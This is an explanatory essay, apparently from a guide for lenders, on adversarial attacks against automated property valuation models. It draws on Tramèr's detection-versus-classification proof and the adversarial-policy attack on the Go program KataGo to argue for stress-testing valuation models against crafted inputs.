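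A car in a photo of a house may be a good clue to its value when nobody is trying to influence the estimate. A lender worried about crafted inputs should be wary of it, because an owner can borrow a car for an afternoon. Such clues may also have little to do with the house itself. A building-age classifier, for example, dated a post-war home correctly mainly because of the roof of a passing black car.

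The test measures which parts of the picture influence the classifier, but not how much they change the estimate. To measure that, a tester could add a car to the picture, or paint one out, and record the difference. The lender can ignore a car that adds £500, but if it adds £20,000, the model's vendor could mask cars before the picture reaches the classifier. The risk also depends on who takes the photograph. The Cambridge images came from Google Street View, and an owner can't easily arrange when its camera passes, whereas a borrower who sends in pictures chooses what they show.

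### Is detection any easier than valuation?

Designers often add a detector because making the model itself reliable seems too hard. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that for image classifiers this is less of a shortcut than it appears. Suppose a system either rejects or correctly classifies every altered image within a distance ε of a normal one, and accepts normal images. Anyone could then use it to build a classifier that never needs to reject:

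1. Take an image that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2.
2. Search all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts. The original is among them, so the search will succeed.
3. Whatever it finds is within ε of the original. The detector accepted it, so its classification must be correct. Give that answer.

A detector that works up to a distance of ε therefore implies a classifier that works up to ε/2. The search in step 2 would take far too long to run in practice, which is one reason for the "nearly" in the title. Tramèr still used the proof to check the claims made for thirteen published detectors, and found that eleven of them would imply classifiers far more robust than any known. It is more likely that the designers tested their detectors with attacks that were too weak.

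The argument assumes that the correct answer stays the same within distance ε of the original input, and that the detector has no information beyond the image. Neither assumption fits property valuation very well.

A floor-area register gives a system outside information, so it can reject the claim that an 80-square-metre home has 100. Tramèr's construction would also turn that system into one that values the home properly, but such a system is easy to build anyway, because the lender only has to enter the register's figure. When the register is reliable, the theorem still holds, but it is no longer a reason to expect detection to be hard.

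Without outside information, detection is harder than Tramèr's title suggests, because no detector, however much computing power it has, can distinguish a false row from an identical true one.

Small lies that fall within a register's tolerance are between these extremes. In the invented town, a home that really measures 88 square metres is worth £349,000, and an 80-square-metre home whose owner claims 88 is worth £325,000. The lender has to accept honest owners, so it gives both homes the same estimate, which must be wrong by at least £12,000 for one of them. Only better evidence, such as a new measurement, can reduce this error.

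### Confident in lost positions

A program playing Go always sees the true board position. KataGo, which plays better than the best humans, estimates its chance of winning throughout the game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker could query KataGo's network during training, and it went on to win more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

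The attacking program won by leading KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring, not by playing well in the ordinary sense. KataGo didn't detect the danger and kept estimating a high chance of winning until it was too late for the ring to escape. The same attack worked on other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

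KataGo's estimate was normally excellent because it had learned from millions of games between strong versions of itself, but those games rarely contained these rings. An AVM's confidence score has the same limitation when it is calculated from errors on ordinary sales.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for the Go program KataGo. One trained KataGo on positions from the known ring attack, another alternated between training new attackers and training the program against them, and the third replaced its network with a different type. Some stopped the original attacker, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the improved program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring attack.

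A lender that retrains its model on the false rows from a test should run the whole search again, because trying the old rows on the new model would show only whether it had learned those examples. The lender should also repeat the search when a vendor updates the AVM or when the lender itself moves a cut-off.

Input checks could not have protected KataGo, because the stones that misled it were really on the board. The nearest equivalent in property is a home whose real features trigger a quirk in the model. In an earlier example, one AVM added £30,000 for a lift, even for a ground-floor flat. A developer who noticed this could put a lift in a low building so that the AVM overvalued every ground-floor flat, and the data would still match the building plans. To find such cases, the tester should also search for rows describing changes that an owner could actually make, and compare the increase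 in the estimate with what buyers have paid for the same feature.
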